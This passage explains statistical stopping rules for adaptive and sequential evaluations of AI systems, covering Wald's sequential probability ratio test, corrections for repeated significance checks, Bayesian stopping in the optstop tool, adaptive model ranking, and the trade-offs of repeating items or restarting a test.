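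Stopping at a target standard error can also make the errors in score estimates partly predictable. *A Consideration for Variable Length Adaptive Tests* (Wingersky, 1989) reports Stocking's finding that, in such tests, an examinee's true score and the number of items predicted with some accuracy whether the estimate was too high or too low. Stocking suspected that the cause was the formula for the standard error, which is exact only for very long tests.

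A tester can instead look for unusual answer patterns directly. One common statistic squares the surprise on each answer and divides it by the expected square. When an item's difficulty matches the ability estimate, right and wrong answers are equally surprising, so the result is always 1. Because adaptive tests consist mostly of such items, the statistic has little power to detect unusual patterns in them.

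Comparing the opening with the rest of the test works better. Suppose someone got the first five items right at difficulties from 0 to 2, and the next 35 answers alone give an ability estimate of 0. At that ability, the chance of such a streak is one in 900, as calculated earlier. Even if that estimate is one standard error too low, the chance is only about one in 290.

Among thousands of records, a few will look this odd by chance. Asking more questions is the sensible response. Deleting the surprising answers would bias the scores, especially if the tester checked only for lucky answers.

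### Deciding whether a system is above a threshold

Often the tester needs only a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a system's ability is above a level that calls for extra safeguards. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed for quality control in the 1940s, is designed for such decisions. Thompson describes the version for IRT.

The tester picks one ability below the threshold and one above it, then accepts a chance α of passing a system at the lower ability and a chance β of failing one at the higher ability. After each answer, the computer divides the probability of all the answers so far at the higher ability by their probability at the lower one. The test ends with a "pass" if this ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and with a "fail" if it drops to β/(1 − α).

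Suppose the threshold is 0, the two abilities are −0.5 and 0.5, and both error rates are 5%. The limits are then 19 and 1/19. If every item is a Rasch item of difficulty 0, the stronger system has a 62% chance of success and the weaker one 38%. Each right answer multiplies the ratio by 1.65, and each wrong answer divides it by 1.65. Multiplying by 1.65 six times takes the ratio past 19, so the system passes once it has six more right answers than wrong ones, and fails once it has six more wrong than right.

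| Distance from the threshold (logits) | Chance of a wrong verdict | Average number of items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | either verdict equally likely | 36 |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 22 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 13 |

A fixed test with the same 4.7% error rate would need about 44 items. Thompson notes that the sequential test is most efficient when the items are most informative at the threshold rather than at the current estimate. Aiming every item at the threshold also prevents early answers from leading to unsuitable items.

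Early luck can still affect the verdict. A system at −0.5 has a 5% chance of getting its first three items right. If it does, its chance of a false pass rises from 4.7% to 22%. About a quarter of its false passes begin this way. The next table compares two remedies for that system.

| Rule | False passes, all starts | False passes after three lucky answers | Average number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
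| Lead of six | 4.7% | 22% | 22 |
| Lead of six, at least 20 items | 3.6% | 13% | 28 |
| Lead of seven | 2.9% | 13% | 27 |

Requiring a lead of seven protects against the lucky start as well as the minimum length does, and it produces fewer errors overall with slightly fewer items. This supports Thompson's view that a minimum length is "not psychometrically necessary".

The calculation assumes that answers are independent and that the difficulties are correct. If the first seven items share a topic the system has memorised, a lead of seven can end the test at once. A minimum test length helps prevent this, provided the extra items cover other topics.

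In Thompson's simulation, 10,000 examinees took tests of 20 to 200 items with a pass mark of −0.5. With the two abilities set 0.3 logits above and below the mark, the sequential test averaged 39.3 items and classified 95.7% of examinees correctly. A fixed test classified 96.1% correctly with 200 items and 93.6% with 50. About 6% of those who should have failed passed, or 1.85% of all examinees. The 6% rate is above the 2.5% that corresponds to Thompson's example of 95% accuracy, because the limits on error don't cover people between the two chosen abilities.

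*AgentAssay* (2026) applies the same test to an AI agent's success rate. Suppose the agent should succeed in 90% of runs and the tester wants to detect a drop to 80%, accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a drop. By the paper's formulas, the test needs about 54 runs on average whether or not the rate has dropped, compared with about 100 for a test with a fixed number of runs. One failure counts as much as about six successes, so two unlucky failures at the start take about 12 successes to cancel.

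For tests of fixed length, *AgentAssay* adds the verdict "inconclusive". If the required success rate is 85%, an agent that succeeds in 90 of 100 runs gets this verdict, because the runs don't yet establish that its true rate is that high. With 180 successes in 200 runs, it passes.

### Checking the results repeatedly

A tester who runs an ordinary significance test after every batch of answers and stops at the first significant result will mistake many lucky streaks for real effects. With five evenly spaced checks, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% gives a false alarm about 14% of the time. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) propose a standard correction from clinical trials, which applies the same stricter significance threshold at every check. For five checks, the threshold would be about 1.6%.

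Arviv and colleagues tried the method on stored results from 206 models that process images and text. Stopping once the score was known to within 2.5 percentage points reduced the evaluation needed by 80%. Their correction requires the tester to set the number of checks in advance. According to *Are We Testing Too Much?*, other methods allow a check after every result, but comparing two closely matched models may still require almost the full benchmark.

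Bayesian methods do not correct for repeated checks, because the updated distribution depends only on the prior and the answers. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a Bayesian program from the UK AI Security Institute. It estimates an average score directly and needs no calibrated difficulties. By default, it stops when the 97% credible interval, the range that should contain the true score with 97% probability, is narrower than a chosen width.

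Pilditch tested three types of score at three levels of performance, with a target width of 5 percentage points. Each of the nine evaluations had about 200 items with 10 attempts at each. Pilditch ran all the attempts and recorded where the program would have stopped. Stopping there would have avoided 57% to 97% of the attempts, and the shortened scores differed from the full ones by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. With right-or-wrong scoring, the program still used at least 318 answers, so these results provide little evidence about tests with 20 or 30 answers.

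Pilditch describes the narrow interval as a target for precision, not a guarantee of accuracy. In simulations with right-or-wrong answers, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. This is probably because the interval describes the average over the items tested and leaves out the luck of which items came up. That luck contributed half of the total variance in this simulation, and omitting it would reduce the 94% to about 82%.

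Early failures are especially dangerous when successes are rare. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts may fail the first 50, and the interval around zero will look narrow. Whenever the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. In one simulation with a true rate of 0.65%, Pilditch set this safeguard to apply below 10%. The program stopped after 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%, compared with 120 attempts and an estimate of 2.7% without the safeguard. At the default threshold of 1%, an estimate of 2.7% would apparently not trigger the safeguard.

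For ratings on a scale, optstop also guards against a "false peak", which occurs when a few early ratings happen to agree. A narrow interval around the most common rating is not enough for it to stop if the ratings as a whole still look widely spread.

Pilditch's method requires items in random order, and Pilditch warns that choosing items adaptively may invalidate the method's stopping decisions. A tester therefore can't simply add the method to an adaptive test.

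### Ranking several models at once

If the aim is a ranking, the tester can stop testing models whose order is already clear. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* does this for tasks with continuous scores, such as translation quality. The expected score follows the Rasch curve, and the score variance is P × (1 − P)/a², where P is now the expected score and a is the discrimination. The average discrimination in the experiments was 3.2, so one graded answer gave about ten times as much information as a well-matched Rasch item.

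Every model first answers at least 10 items. The computer then keeps testing only neighbouring models in the ranking whose order is less than 95% certain, favouring the cheaper model of each pair. If the budget runs out before a pair's order reaches 95% certainty, it reports a tie.

The experiments used 21 models and five datasets, some scored in several ways. Each trial ranked four models after calibration on the other 17, with a budget equivalent to 20 items per model, or about 2% of the full evaluation. The adaptive test with the stopping rule had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the full results, compared with 0.62 for random items with the same budget. This means that it put about 87% of model pairs in the right order, instead of 81%. A fixed-length adaptive test reached 0.78, but the stopping rule used 32% fewer items.

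When the method declared one model better than another, it was right 99% of the time, partly because it called 51% of pairs ties. The full evaluation found only 26% too close to call.

The 95% certainty applies to each comparison separately. Five ranked models form four neighbouring pairs, so the chance of at least one wrong order can reach 18%. The savings also exclude the work of calibration, and they outweigh it only after about 70 evaluations on the same dataset.

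If a model gets lucky on its first 10 answers and appears clearly ahead of its neighbours, the computer stops testing it, so no later answers can correct the estimate. Testing resumes only if a neighbour's estimate moves closer. The 99% accuracy suggests that this rarely puts two models in the wrong order, at least for models similar to those in the calibration.

### Repeating an item

People remember questions, so a tester can rarely learn much by asking the same one again. But an AI model can attempt an item many times in separate sessions, as with Wang and colleagues' 40 attempts per item. If the model's answers vary, the repeats average out the chance variation between attempts, but they don't correct for an item that happens to suit the model.

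Suppose items are typically 1 logit easier or harder for this model than their recorded difficulties. The variance of a Rasch estimate from k items with m attempts at each is then roughly (4/m + 1)/k. The table shows four ways to spend 40 queries.

| Items | Attempts per item | Reported standard error | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 0.32 | about 0.35 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.32 | about 0.39 |
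| 4 | 10 | 0.32 | about 0.59 |
| 1 | 40 | 0.32 | about 1.05 |

If the reported standard error treats every attempt as separate evidence, it is the same in every row, so a stopping rule based on it would end the test too early when the tester uses many repeats. New items are better than repeats whenever the bank has suitable ones.

Repeating items is more useful for finding out what kind of luck occurred. Suppose a model with an ability of 0 solved five items at difficulties from 0 to 2. If the cause was chance variation between attempts, the model should solve only one or two of them the second time. If it solves all five again, the cause is more likely memorised answers, a favourable topic or wrong difficulty values, and the tester needs items from elsewhere.

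Repeats are also the right choice when the question is about one particular input, such as whether a model reliably refuses a certain dangerous request. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) simulates this with 100 inputs, each with a required success rate of 95%, and compares ways of choosing which input to sample next. In its borderline case, five inputs have a true success rate of 93%. A fixed-length test would need about 1,500 attempts on a single input to tell 93% from 95% with 5% error rates.

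### Restarting from another difficulty

A tester can also run the adaptive test again from a different starting difficulty, with fresh items and no results carried over from the first run. This can reveal an error that a longer first run would not. For the language model that had memorised 40% of the hard items, a lucky start and an ordinary one would give estimates about 1.8 logits apart. With 40 items in each run, that gap is four times the standard error of the difference.

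Comparing two short runs reveals only large discrepancies. If each run has 20 well-matched Rasch items, the two estimates must differ by more than 1.24 logits to exceed the usual 95% margin for chance. If they agree, the computer can score all 40 answers together to get a more precise estimate.

The closest evidence on restarts comes from Pilditch, who shuffled the items in each of the nine evaluations 15 times and applied the stopping rule again. For right-or-wrong and continuous scores, the estimates typically varied by less than 0.6 percentage points between orders, which suggests that item order had little effect on them. But the replays reused the same stored answers, and the choice of items did not depend on earlier results, so they could not show whether a second adaptive run would escape the effects of a bad start.

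The tester should decide in advance when to restart and should keep both results. Reporting the better of two 20-item runs would raise the score by about 0.25 logits on average, even if neither run had an unusual start.
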